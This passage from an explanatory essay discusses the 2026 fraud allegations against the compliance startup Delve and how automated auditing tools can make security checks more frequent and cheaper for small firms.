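All of these tools examine a system. The dispute over Delve, a startup that automated compliance paperwork, is about whether a compliance report can be produced without checking anything. Delve sold help with data protection and security rules, not AI safety. Two MIT students left university in 2023 to build it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

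In 2026, anonymous Substack posts accused Delve of fraud. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the posts alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports for different customers, fabricated evidence of security measures, and used unaccredited overseas firms to certify the results. Delve disputed the claims and said the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. Several customers announced that they were moving to competitors.

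The startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, then cut ties with it. Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* quotes a post in which Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split. Delve's leaders later replied that the evidence pointed to "a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower". According to TechDaily's *Delve's Reputation Takes a Hit*, they also admitted growing too fast and falling short of their own standards, and apologised to customers. The allegations remained unproven in the spring 2026 coverage.

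Delve's explanation is somewhat plausible, since two small companies that rent the same cloud service and follow the same security standard may need nearly identical descriptions of their controls. Settling the matter would therefore require checking the evidence behind the similar wording, such as a dated record showing that a particular company removed a former employee's access.

If the allegations are true, the problem is worse than crowding out, in which a developer at least does the measured task. A customer who could buy a convincing report without any checks would have no reason to do even that task. The customers may not have known, and if so, they were also deceived about their own security. The New York bias audit that used random scores had a similar result.

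### What automation can improve

The same kind of software can also make checks more frequent. Suppose a company accidentally switches off the log that records who opens customer files. If an auditor checks once a year and the mistake is equally likely on any day, it will go unnoticed for six months on average. A program that checks every night will find it within a day. Assessments from trail ML, for example, run again whenever the underlying evidence changes.

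Automation can also help small firms, which cannot afford a team of specialists. garak, PyRIT and the open-source version of Promptfoo are free, and most benchmarks in Inspect Evals need only half a gigabyte of memory. The remaining expense is mainly staff time and model usage. With its default settings in NVIDIA's auditing service, garak sends about 79,000 requests, which can be costly with an expensive model. None of the vendors' material measures how much small firms save overall or whether they spend the savings on other safety work.

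Frequent checks are most valuable where a program can directly observe what the check is meant to establish. A program can check every night that the log is on, but not whether anyone reads it or whether the people on the list of authorised users should have access.
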